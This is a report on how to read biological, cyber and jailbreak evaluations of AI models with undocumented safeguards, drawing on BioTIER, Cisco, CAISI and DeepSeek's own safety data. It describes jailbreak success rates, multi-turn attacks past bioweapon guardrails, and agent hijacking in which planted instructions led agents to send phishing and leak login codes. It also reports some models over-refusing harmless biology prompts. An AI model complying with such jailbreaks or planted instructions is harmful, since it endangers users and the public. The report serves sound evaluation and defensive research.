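# Interpreting Dangerous-Capability Results for AI Models Whose Intended Safeguards Are Unknown

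## What evaluators know and do not know about an undocumented model

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how much an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, such as by building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, or how far the model can act on its own. Developers run these tests, usually before they release a model, and so do outsiders, including government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). To interpret a score, an outsider would like to know the model's intended safeguards. These are the protections the developer meant to provide, whether or not they work, and the threats and users they were meant to cover. The developers of many capable models have published little or nothing about these safeguards.

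Evaluators can learn a good deal about an undocumented model by testing it. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters, evaluators can ask it any question as often as their budget allows and count the answers. The developer's reasoning is harder to recover, because counting answers doesn't show whether anyone at the company considered biological weapons, how capable they thought the model was, or what they expected to stop a malicious user.

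### What a developer's documents would settle

That reasoning normally appears in a system card, a developer's published account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards (some companies call it a model card). A good card is based on a threat model, which describes one route to harm, including who is attempting what, with what resources, and which of the model's abilities would make the difference. A safety policy applies to all of a company's models and commits the company in advance to specific protections once test results pass a set level.

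*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist of 28 criteria for what a good card should report about chemical and biological tests. A card earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The checklist grades only reporting, so a card could earn every point while describing a dangerous model and a poor test, provided a reader could discover both from the text.

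Under the first criterion, the card must describe the threat model by naming the type of actor, the route of misuse and the AI abilities of concern. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample wording, the actors are a small group with at most an undergraduate science education and about $15,000. They want to make a pathogen from the top tier of the US government's list of dangerous agents, and their main obstacle is laboratory technique. From this, an evaluator can tell why the developer tested advice on laboratory troubleshooting. The card must also give the scores that would "rule in" or "rule out" the ability, and state whether the developer chose them before running the test. The sample sets the line at 60%, the score of science undergraduates. A result below it is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, and a result above it calls for more tests.

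Other criteria cover how the testers treated the model, and they matter as much for an outsider's test as for the developer's own. A card must list the safeguards active during each test, since a filter or a refusal can lower a score without reducing the model's underlying ability. A model may also score badly on hazardous biology because its developer trained the knowledge out, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that an adversary may be able to restore it. The card should also give the number of questions the model refused and describe any attempt to get past the refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer what it would otherwise refuse.

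The card must also cover elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. This includes the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the limits on computing time. The sample text describes a red team that spent 240 hours preparing its attacks, which included 47 jailbreaking techniques. A low score after that much work, unlike one after an afternoon of plain prompting, is decent evidence that the model cannot do the task.

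Outside testers can supply nearly all of this information for their own experiments, except the threat model and the thresholds. If the developer has published neither, testers have to write both and judge the model against their own idea of acceptable risk. Their verdict then does not show whether the model met the developer's standard.

### Capability, safeguards and where the safeguards sit

In a capability evaluation, a tester might ask a model to find the mistake in a virology protocol and mark the answer right or wrong. In a safeguard evaluation, a tester might ask for help with spreading a virus and record whether the model declines. The usual result of a safeguard evaluation is a refusal rate, the share of requests that a model or service declines.

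xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) contains both for one model. With safeguards removed, the version of Grok 4 that xAI offers to software developers answered 60% of a set of virology troubleshooting questions correctly, against 22.1% for human experts. With safeguards in place, it answered practically none of a collection of thousands of plainly harmful requests. A reader given only the first figure would find the service alarming, and a reader given only the second would have no idea how much the refusals were holding back.

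Capability results and safeguard results are easy to mix up. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) from SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, compares models' capabilities on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities. It lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.0%, but a footnote explains that Opus 4.8 refused every task, so the score reflects safeguards rather than capability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a different test, of writing exploits, with the filters around Opus 4.8 switched off. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, well above the 21.4% scored by the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

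Safeguards can also be part of the model or separate from it. A model-level safeguard is built into the weights, for example by training the model to decline to explain how to make a nerve agent. A system-level safeguard surrounds the model, such as a separate program that blocks messages about biological weapons before the model receives them. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives separate scores for the two. The input filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests, and 20% when the requests included a prompt injection (text designed to override a system's instructions). The model itself answered 5% to 7% of requests that broke xAI's policy, depending on the version.

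Developers often put a refusal policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a service places ahead of each conversation, as xAI did for Grok 4. The policy works only if the model follows it, but the service supplies it, so it belongs with the system-level safeguards. The protections a tester meets depend on the access path, the route by which a user reaches the model. The developer's own service normally has both model-level and system-level safeguards. A third-party host may add its own filters or none, and a person running downloaded weights on their own hardware has only the safeguards in the weights.

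### Degrees of silence

A model can be undocumented in several ways. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute compares the safety evidence of nine companies, helps to distinguish them. Mistral Large 3, released by the French company Mistral on 2 December 2025, comes closest to being wholly undocumented. The Institute's entries for biological, chemical and cyber tests read "Not Mentioned", and the European Open Source AI Index (2026) found no preprint or paper for the model. However, Mistral lists a documentation archive for it, and a company can run tests without publishing them, so one can conclude only that the Institute found no dangerous-capability results. The Institute made the same entries for DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, although DeepSeek has published some safety information at other times.

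Z.ai, a Beijing company, published a technical report for its model GLM-5. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai released the same version that had gone through its final safety tests, but the report contains no details of those tests. It gives a CyberGym score of 43.2% but does not connect the score to any assessment of risk. CAISI noted that Z.ai reported no safeguard results for the later GLM-5.2.

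Some model documentation appears only after release. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and on 10 July the blogger Willison (2025) pointed out that it had no model card. A week later Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote that the company had not answered questions about whether a card existed or ever would. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had run dangerous-capability tests, but he gave no results. The card that xAI eventually published has a "last updated" date of 20 August. Until it appeared, outsiders knew about the tests but not their results.

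A year later the company did much the same, with a shorter delay. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 launched on 8 July 2026. The newsletter *Model Drop* found no card at launch, and SpaceXAI dated its card 14 July. California's SB 53 now requires large developers of frontier models to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they deploy a model, so even a delay of days can raise a legal question.

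Meta's card for Muse Spark is an example of full documentation because it ties the results to a policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological misuse before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them, and the second rating met Meta's threshold for release. An outsider who extracts a hazardous answer from Muse Spark therefore has evidence against a specific published claim. Outsiders can check Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 in the same way.

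Many models are only partly documented. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it announced that it had reduced the model's offensive hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the announcement as a launch post rather than a technical report, but an unusually frank one about how Moonshot measured and cut the model's ability to write working exploits. Evaluators therefore have a stated intention for hacking, but they cannot assume that it extends to biology.

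American companies publish the most detailed model cards, but poor disclosure is not limited to Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute gave failing overall grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. It also cautioned that Chinese firms may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they deal with their regulators through other channels, including filings and security assessments before deployment. No binding national rule in China explicitly addressed frontier risks when the Institute wrote, but a Chinese developer may still have given its regulator information about a model that foreign testers will never see.

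### One score, four possible histories

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases an open-weight model with no safety document. A tester downloads it, asks 100 hazardous biology questions and gets answers to 90, a refusal rate of 10%. The tester has recorded only whether the model answered, so nobody yet knows how many of the answers are correct.

The developer may have tested the model, found it too weak to matter and decided that it needed no biological safeguard. In that case the developer would have expected the 90% answer rate, and the tester should check the developer's assessment by marking the answers. If most are wrong, the developer was right and the model does little harm by answering, but if most are correct, the developer underestimated the model's capability.

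The developer may instead have relied on a filter in its own service, which a tester working from downloaded weights would not encounter. If the same 100 questions were put through the service, the tester might get five answers. Each figure would be accurate for its own access path, but the developer would have to explain why it published the weights without the filter.

If the developer had tried to train the model to refuse such questions, the 90% points to a failed safeguard, one that was built for the hazard but does not cover the request or does not hold under pressure. The ten refusals are then worth examining closely. If they were responses to the ten most bluntly worded questions, the model probably learned to refuse blunt wording rather than dangerous content, which is a specific problem the developer can fix.

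The company may also never have thought about biology. In that case, it never built a safeguard for this hazard, and the ten refusals are probably by-products of training against something else, such as violent crime. The company would then need to develop a threat model before improving its refusal training.

A developer can hold several of these positions at once. xAI deployed dedicated filters against biological and chemical weapons for Grok 4 because the model was strong in those fields. It judged its basic refusal policy sufficient for hacking, since models were still much weaker than human professionals. It did not evaluate nuclear or radiological abilities, reasoning that governments restrict the information and the materials. Before xAI published the model card, an outsider who obtained a harmful answer in any of these areas could not have known which of these decisions explained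 it.

Evaluators disagree about how much such histories should matter. Some judge the model by how it behaves as released, so 90 hazardous answers count against it whatever its developer intended. Others reply that evaluators must judge a safeguard by what it was meant to do, because a filter cannot have failed a test that did not include it. A third view is that only capability matters once anyone can download the weights, because users who run the model themselves can remove its refusals. A fourth is that only marginal risk matters, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what is already available. On this view, the 90% means little until someone compares it with a baseline such as another model, human experts or no AI help.

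## The view that the released model's behaviour is what counts

Evaluators who judge a model by its behaviour focus on what the user receives. If someone asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus, it either answers or refuses, and the developer's plans make no difference to that person or to anyone they might harm. Attackers can also look for the most capable model that will answer their question, which *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) calls "model shopping". This takes no skill beyond knowing what models exist, so one company's strict refusals offer little protection if a comparable model from another company answers freely.

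Testers can also measure every model's behaviour in the same way, putting identical questions to a model with a long system card and to a model with none, and marking the answers by the same rules. If they had to know each developer's intentions first, a company could escape a bad result by publishing nothing about its safeguards.

The Chinese company DeepSeek is a good case for examining this view because outsiders have tested its models repeatedly but know little about its plans. It released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a post by the research group FAR.AI, lists R1 as having no reported safety evaluation.

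### Anthropic's questions about biological weapons

In February 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Jordan Schneider of the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that Anthropic had run its national security evaluations on DeepSeek's models. The part he described tests whether a model can produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei said that DeepSeek's model did worse than basically any other Anthropic had tested, because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing such information.

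Amodei gave no figures, sample questions or model version, so listeners could not check the claim or tell how many of the answers were correct. He also qualified it, saying he did not think that current models were "literally dangerous in this way" but that they might be later that year or the year after. He had an interest in the result because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, which he described in the same interview as perhaps joining the few companies able to train the strongest models, and because he was arguing for export controls that would limit DeepSeek's supply of chips.

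Anthropic's later statements were more measured than the earlier "absolutely no blocks". In a letter to the White House science office that March, Anthropic (2025) wrote that R1 had answered most questions about turning biological agents into weapons, even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear. The company added that R1 did not show capabilities directly relevant to national security.

In September, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, provided figures in written answers to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Clark (2025) reported in *Questions for the Record* that Anthropic had tested R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, on 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons that specialists rated "concerning". The model refused four of them, while Anthropic's own Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

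These numbers support Anthropic's ranking, but the contrast is smaller than Amodei implied. R1-0528 refused about 17% of the questions and the Claude models about half, so Claude answered 11 or 12 of the same 24. A committee member had suggested to Clark that Claude consistently refused such requests, but it did not on this set. The sample is also small, and Amodei cannot have been talking about R1-0528, which did not exist yet. What the models could do matters more, and Clark reported that neither version of R1 had capabilities that would create materially new national security risks.

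Clark (2025) had taken a harder line in his testimony to the committee that June, saying that DeepSeek's systems carried the same risks as other companies' models but lacked the interventions that reduce them. He said Anthropic saw signs of intervention mainly to make the models conform to Chinese Communist Party doctrine. If he was right, DeepSeek knew how to train a model to avoid a subject and had chosen to do so for political subjects rather than dangerous ones. But that is an inference about the company's priorities, and a count of refusals cannot establish it.

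### Jailbreak tests across many kinds of harm

Amodei's remark often appears next to a figure of 100%, which comes from a different test. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and at Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm owned by the networking company Cisco, tested R1 at the end of January 2025. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests, and used a program to search for a jailbreak for each one. Software flagged the refusals, and people helped to verify the jailbreaks. The test cost less than $50, and the program found a working jailbreak for each of the 50 requests.

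Cisco described this as a stark contrast with other leading models, but the size of the contrast depends on the model. The same attack succeeded 96% of the time against Meta's Llama 3.1 (Gizmodo, *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers*), 86% against OpenAI's GPT-4o (Fisher, 2025, *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its “Safety and Security”*), and 26% against OpenAI's o1-preview, the most resistant model (Dyos, 2025, *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*).

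On 50 requests, those percentages come to 50 failures for R1, 48 for Llama 3.1, 43 for GPT-4o and 13 for o1-preview. A model that would comply with 94% of all such requests still has about a one in twenty chance of complying with all 50, so the test cannot reliably distinguish R1 from Llama. Fisher similarly concluded from Cisco's chart that R1 had not done considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o. If any model stood out, it was o1-preview, which resisted far better than those two widely used American models.

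Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning, might have damaged R1's safety mechanisms. The comparison gives this little support. According to Cisco, o1-preview was the only other reasoning model in the test, and it did best. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o were not reasoning models and did almost as badly as R1. It is just as possible that DeepSeek never built much protection into R1.

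Cisco's 100% rate is also not specific to biology, because it combines results from all the categories tested. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists chemical weapons among HarmBench's categories, along with cybercrime, misinformation, harassment and copyright violations. The 50 requests were spread over at least six categories, so most categories can have had only a handful each. Amodei's remark concerned biological weapons but had no published numbers, and Cisco's numbers mostly covered other subjects, so neither can supply the evidence the other lacks.

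A government test followed in September 2025, when CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). Most of the 19 benchmarks measured performance rather than safety. NIST summarised the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. According to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), CAISI used downloaded weights, not the developers' own services. The DeepSeek results therefore describe the models without any filter that the company's own service might add. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 have no public weights, so CAISI must have tested those three some other way.

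Under a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American reference models. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. On CAISI's evidence, DeepSeek was an outlier among the models tested. The gap between R1-0528 and the American models is far wider than any Cisco found between R1 and Llama or GPT-4o. The two tests used different requests and attacks, so the figures don't form a trend, but the choice of comparison models may also explain part of the difference. Cisco compared R1 with models from 2024, while CAISI compared its successor with the newest American models of 2025.

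CAISI also measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to turn the agent against its user. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. Ticong reports that in one part of this evaluation, a DeepSeek R1 agent tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

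Hijacking results and refusal rates measure different risks. A refusal rate measures how often a model turns down a user who asks for something harmful, such as help making a weapon. In a hijacking, an agent harms a user who has asked for nothing wrong, because it cannot distinguish that user's instructions from a stranger's. A company choosing office software should worry a great deal about hijacking, but the result has almost no bearing on whether a terrorist could learn anything from the model.

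NIST reported no separate result for biology in the DeepSeek evaluation, but CAISI did report one in its later assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American reference models, yet seemed potentially more robust against jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. Evaluators therefore cannot safely assume that a model with weak jailbreak resistance also has weak biological safeguards, or the reverse.

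CAISI, or at least its political leadership, also had a stake in its finding. The summary opens with the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, declaring that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is a reason to prefer tests that put every developer's models through the same published procedure.

### A uniform test of 52 models

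BioTIER, which Marshall and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published in July 2026, is the closest thing to such a test for biology. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. The prompts vary in length, tone and directness, so that a model cannot score well just by refusing every prompt that contains a word like "weaponization".

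The larger part, BioTIER-refuse, contains 398 prompts that a model should decline to answer for an ordinary member of the public. Of these, 249 concern what the team calls catastrophe avoidance, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens or evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders. Marshall and colleagues want developers to remove this material from training data as well as have models refuse to discuss it. The other 149 concern research with both beneficial and harmful uses, such as how to isolate a virus from bat guano. Marshall and colleagues would let verified scientists have these answers.

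The remaining 144 prompts, which a model should always answer, form BioTIER-permit. They cover ordinary biology and borderline but harmless questions, such as how to distinguish the antibodies left by a vaccine from those left by an infection. Without these prompts, a model that refused everything would get the best score.

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026. They gave each model each prompt ten times, in a single message with no tools, worked examples or jailbreak, and averaged the results. If a model had adjustable reasoning, they used the highest publicly available setting.

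A response was graded as a refusal if the developer's service reported blocking it. Otherwise, three smaller models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic voted on whether the response contained the specific content the prompt had asked for. An answer with warnings still counted as an answer, while a response with only generic or related information counted as a refusal. The three graders all agreed about 96% of the time. If a response was empty, the graders looked at the model's reasoning where they could recover it, and otherwise counted the response as a refusal.

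What Marshall and colleagues call "compliance" on BioTIER-refuse is the refusal rate on its 398 prompts. A selection shows how far apart the models are:

| Model | Developer | Refusal rate on high-risk prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 96.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 80.2% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 73.4% |
| gpt-oss 120B | OpenAI | 47.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 33.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 28.1% |
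| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Google | about 9–12% |
| Mistral Large 3, Medium 3.1 and Medium 3.5 | Mistral | 9.1–10.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 5.6% |

Each figure holds only for the date of testing, because when the team re-ran four models in July, the figures for three of them had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points.

DeepSeek-V3.1 came last. Marshall and colleagues counted a prompt as refused only if the model declined it in at least seven of the ten runs, and by that rule DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 prompts. The high threshold is reasonable because an attacker can repeat a refused prompt. Even if all 19 refusals were among the 249 catastrophe-avoidance prompts, the model would still have answered 230 of them, so its low score does not come only from answering the other 149.

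The figures for the model-shopping argument come from the same count. Someone using DeepSeek-V3.1 alone could get a response to 379 of the prompts. Adding a second permissive model brought the total to 384, and six models together reached 388. The other 46 models added nothing, because every model refused the remaining ten prompts. For someone who only wanted some answer, access to one permissive model made nearly all the other companies' refusals irrelevant.

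DeepSeek was not alone at the bottom of the table, and the other low scorers were not all Chinese or secretive. Google publishes safety reports on its models, yet its Gemini 2.5 models refused only about one high-risk prompt in ten. OpenAI's GPT-4 generation refused between 11% and 26%. Mistral's models refused about as few as Google's did. Mistral has a documentation archive, but the Future of Life Institute could find no dangerous-capability results from the company. The developer's country and the length of its documents would have been poor predictors of these scores, which is a fair argument for testing the models instead.

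BioTIER also found a gap that no company's documents had mentioned. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in one catastrophe-avoidance theme, which Marshall and colleagues do not name for safety reasons. Even for the four strictest models, all Claude models, this theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the high-risk prompts they wrongly answered.

Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but two of the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered only 76.3% and 78.7%. Their mistaken refusals were mostly on subjects close to harmful ones rather than on biology in general. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered nearly all the harmless prompts, as expected of a model that answers almost anything.

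### Willing answers, correct answers and reasons

A refusal rate measures a model's willingness to answer. The BioTIER graders checked whether an answer contained what the prompt had asked for, so a confident but useless protocol counts the same as a working one. Marshall and colleagues describe the score as an upper limit on access to information, not a measure of how much a response would help anyone in practice. They plan to grade answer quality later.

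R1 shows that a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions can differ greatly from its ability to help someone cause harm. According to Anthropic, it answered most questions about biological weapons but posed no materially new risk. An evaluator who looked only at behaviour would have failed R1 in early 2025, when even its harshest critic did not think it dangerous.

The usual defence of that verdict is that a developer that releases weak models without refusals may later release strong ones the same way. Amodei's warning was about future models, and DeepSeek's later record partly supports him. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much newer model, still refused fewer than 30% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts, and FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that attackers could draw harmful content from it by reusing one jailbreak text across many requests. An early behavioural test would have given fair warning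 about DeepSeek as a developer, though it would have overstated the danger of the model tested.

A harder problem is that a model has no single behaviour to measure. BioTIER uses one plain message per prompt and includes no jailbreaks, long conversations or systematic testing in other languages. A later Cisco report compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation. The success rate was higher over a conversation for GPT-5.4 (24.68%, up from 2.74%) and Gemini 3 Pro (73.35%, up from 18.10%), but lower for some other models, so a ranking based on single messages might not hold under a different method. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reported that Cisco's researchers also got past the biological weapons guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. The models that appear strict in BioTIER may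 therefore be less strict against a patient attacker.

The choice of questions matters about as much as the method of attack. Claude 4 models refused roughly half of Anthropic's 24 questions. On BioTIER, Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90% of the high-risk prompts and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%. Saying that any of these models "refuses dangerous biology questions" is therefore imprecise without specifying the questions. BioTIER's uniform marking does not solve this, because someone still has to decide which prompts a model should refuse. A developer that thinks dual-use research should be open to everyone would lose marks on 149 prompts for acting on that belief.

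The two Claude models also illustrate that a score does not show why a model behaves as it does. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 come from the same company and generation. Marshall and colleagues attribute the gap between Anthropic's stronger and weaker models to the company's decision to reserve its strictest protections, which it calls ASL-3, for its most capable models. Sonnet 4's 28.1% is therefore largely what one would expect from Anthropic's published policy. Nobody outside DeepSeek can say whether the 5.6% for V3.1 reflects a decision, a failed attempt to train refusals or an oversight.

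For some purposes, the reason for the score does not matter. A cloud company deciding whether to host DeepSeek-V3.1 can see from the score that it would have to add its own biology filter. But someone trying to predict how DeepSeek's next model will behave, or to tell DeepSeek what to fix, would need to know which of those explanations is true, and rerunning the same 398 prompts would not reveal it.

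## The view that a safeguard must be judged against what it was meant to do

Some evaluators judge an AI model's safeguard to have failed when it falls short of its specification. A refusal rate such as DeepSeek-V3.1's does not include that specification, so on this view the rate alone cannot show whether a safeguard failed. Similarly, a smoke alarm that stays silent during a carbon monoxide leak has not malfunctioned, because it was designed to detect smoke. A new battery would not help the people in the house, who need a different alarm.

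Knowing what a developer intended matters most when someone wants it to do better. A company that never thought about biological weapons needs to be told about the hazard. One that trained its model to refuse but fell short needs better training examples and a harder test before release. One that weighed the hazard and accepted it will not change its mind over another list of dangerous answers unless the list undermines its original reasoning. An evaluator who reports a "failed safeguard" in all three cases gives useful advice only to the company that tried to build one.

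Knowing what a developer intended also helps with forecasting. A developer that tried to safeguard its model and fell short will probably try again with the next one. A developer that accepted the risk because its model was weak ought to reconsider as its models improve, and an evaluator can ask whether it has.

Nobody outside the company has the specification for an undocumented model, so evaluators have to reconstruct it. They may have a detailed account that the developer gave later, or they may have to guess from what the company left out.

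### DeepSeek's later account of R1

In September 2025, eight months after releasing R1, DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed paper about the model in *Nature*, titled *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The paper's supplement contains a safety report of about eleven pages. Much of the report concerns a filter that testers working from downloaded weights could not have encountered.

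The filter on DeepSeek's official service checks each user message against a list of keywords. If a message matches, the filter sends the exchange to another DeepSeek model, V3, along with 11 safety rules, and V3's review determines whether the service withdraws the answer. One rule forbids advice on hacking and on making dangerous items, including weapons, drugs and "controlled biochemicals". DeepSeek had therefore planned some protection against biological and cyber misuse, at least on its own service.

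DeepSeek measured the filter's effect with 1,120 questions. Its staff wrote 20 in Chinese for each of 28 topics and translated them into English. For a second test, they combined the questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232 templates. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified the responses, and the table gives the share it labeled unsafe.

| Model | Plain questions | Questions with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
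| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| V3 with the filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |

Nearly all of R1's resistance to jailbreaks came from the filter. The filtered service gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than in ordinary use because it rejected 87.3% of the jailbreak prompts and only 27.3% of the plain ones. The 4.3% figure may still make the service look safer than it is. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critique of the *Nature* article, calls the safety evaluation very thorough but objects that all the tests were static, whereas real attackers look for new methods. This objection has some weight because a request that avoids every keyword never reaches V3 for review.

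DeepSeek expected less protection from the weights. It reported that open models have more severe jailbreak problems because people who run them locally have no such filter, and it recommended that developers building services on R1 add one. In the ethics statement of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company acknowledged that jailbreaks could extract plans for making explosives and that further training by users could undo the model's own protections. It rated the model alone as moderately safe, about level with GPT-4o. By the time it made these statements, DeepSeek knew about the weakness and was leaving hosts to fix it, so the weights are a case of accepted risk. Its advice does not protect against someone who downloads R1 to misuse it. The advice also came late. On the day the *Nature* paper appeared, Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put R1's downloads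 from Hugging Face at 10.9 million.

DeepSeek describes some of R1's results more favourably than its figures support. The company wrote that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. In that category, 6.6% of R1's responses were unsafe with the filter on and 28.9% were unsafe without it. The unfiltered rate was the highest of the six models compared, although the results for other companies' models included whatever filters those companies used.

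Cybercrime is one of the report's 28 test topics, but biological and chemical weapons are not, so the only evidence for a biological safeguard is one phrase in the filter's rules. The report also cannot establish what DeepSeek intended in January, because the company took several benchmark scores from a public leaderboard in April 2025, after Anthropic and Cisco had criticised R1, and gave no date for the filter's introduction. The supplement is strong evidence about DeepSeek's service in 2025, moderate evidence about what the company expected of the weights, and weak evidence about its plans at release.

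Even so, it improves on earlier guesses. In April 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) described R1's harmful answers as unsurprising because the model had not had extensive safety training. It also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3. DeepSeek's figures support this, since jailbreaks drew unsafe answers from R1 alone more than twice as often as from V3 alone. The two models share a base but differ in their later training, so R1's reasoning training may have weakened protections that V3 retained, or DeepSeek may have given R1 less safety training. A company would fix the first problem by testing for lost refusals during training, and the second by adding more safety examples.

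### Chinese rules and company promises

If a developer has published nothing about its safeguards, the law may still show which ones it had to build. In 2024 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The document lists more than 30 risks and includes guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history. It also covers keyword libraries, banks of test questions that a model should refuse, and an assessment of those refusals. These requirements are a likely reason that DeepSeek's filter begins with a keyword list.

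The requirements for dangerous capabilities are less strict. TC260 told service providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. A provider could follow that instruction without training its model to refuse any requests. The instruction is therefore evidence that developers had been warned of these risks, but weak evidence that they built safeguards against them.

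The Standardization Administration of China followed with a national standard on the same subject, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, means that it is recommended, not compulsory. In a draft, the administration defined generative AI services as services to the public, and a provider as anyone who offers them through interfaces for users or programmers. DeepSeek's own service fits that definition, as would a third-party host serving the Chinese public, but model weights posted for download do not fit it easily. DeepSeek likewise provided a filter for its own service and advice for everyone else.

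Chinese institutions have also discussed these hazards in public so often that recent ignorance of them is implausible. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the 2025 version of China's AI safety framework covered the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it is not binding. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference in Shanghai reported that the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned of the same misuse there. A state-affiliated think tank later tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against offensive hacking, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Binding law has moved more slowly, and a revision of the Cybersecurity Law created no new obligations for AI developers and did not directly address misuse for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

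For a Chinese model released in 2026, an evaluator can therefore give little weight to the possibility that the company had never heard of the hazard. The engineering team might still not have considered it, since a warning at a conference does not necessarily make it into a training plan.

Voluntary commitments add a little more evidence of what developers intended. China Daily reported that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had made commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Mistral signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which call for each company to publish a framework for managing severe risks. A signature shows that a company accepted some responsibility for a class of risk, but not which requests a given model should refuse. It is most useful when a company later publishes no framework, because the company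 has less excuse after promising one.

### Licences and political answers

Licences are weaker evidence than either. A clause forbidding weapons work would show that the company's lawyers had considered misuse, but a person planning a crime would ignore it. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Kimi K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot could use those agreements to require filters, but customers might never see the terms.

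Hosts' terms matter too, because DeepSeek's advice assumed that hosts would add protection. Just Security also reported that, according to Microsoft's documentation, the company has not evaluated models it does not sell directly, including open-weight Chinese ones, and customers are responsible for evaluating risk and safety. Because the developer relies on the host and the host relies on the customer, a recommended safeguard can easily end up with no one responsible for it.

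A model's behaviour on other subjects can show where its developer put effort. In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on politically sensitive questions in four languages. The model's answers in Chinese agreed with an average of about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points, similar to the share for R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. The average was 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic.

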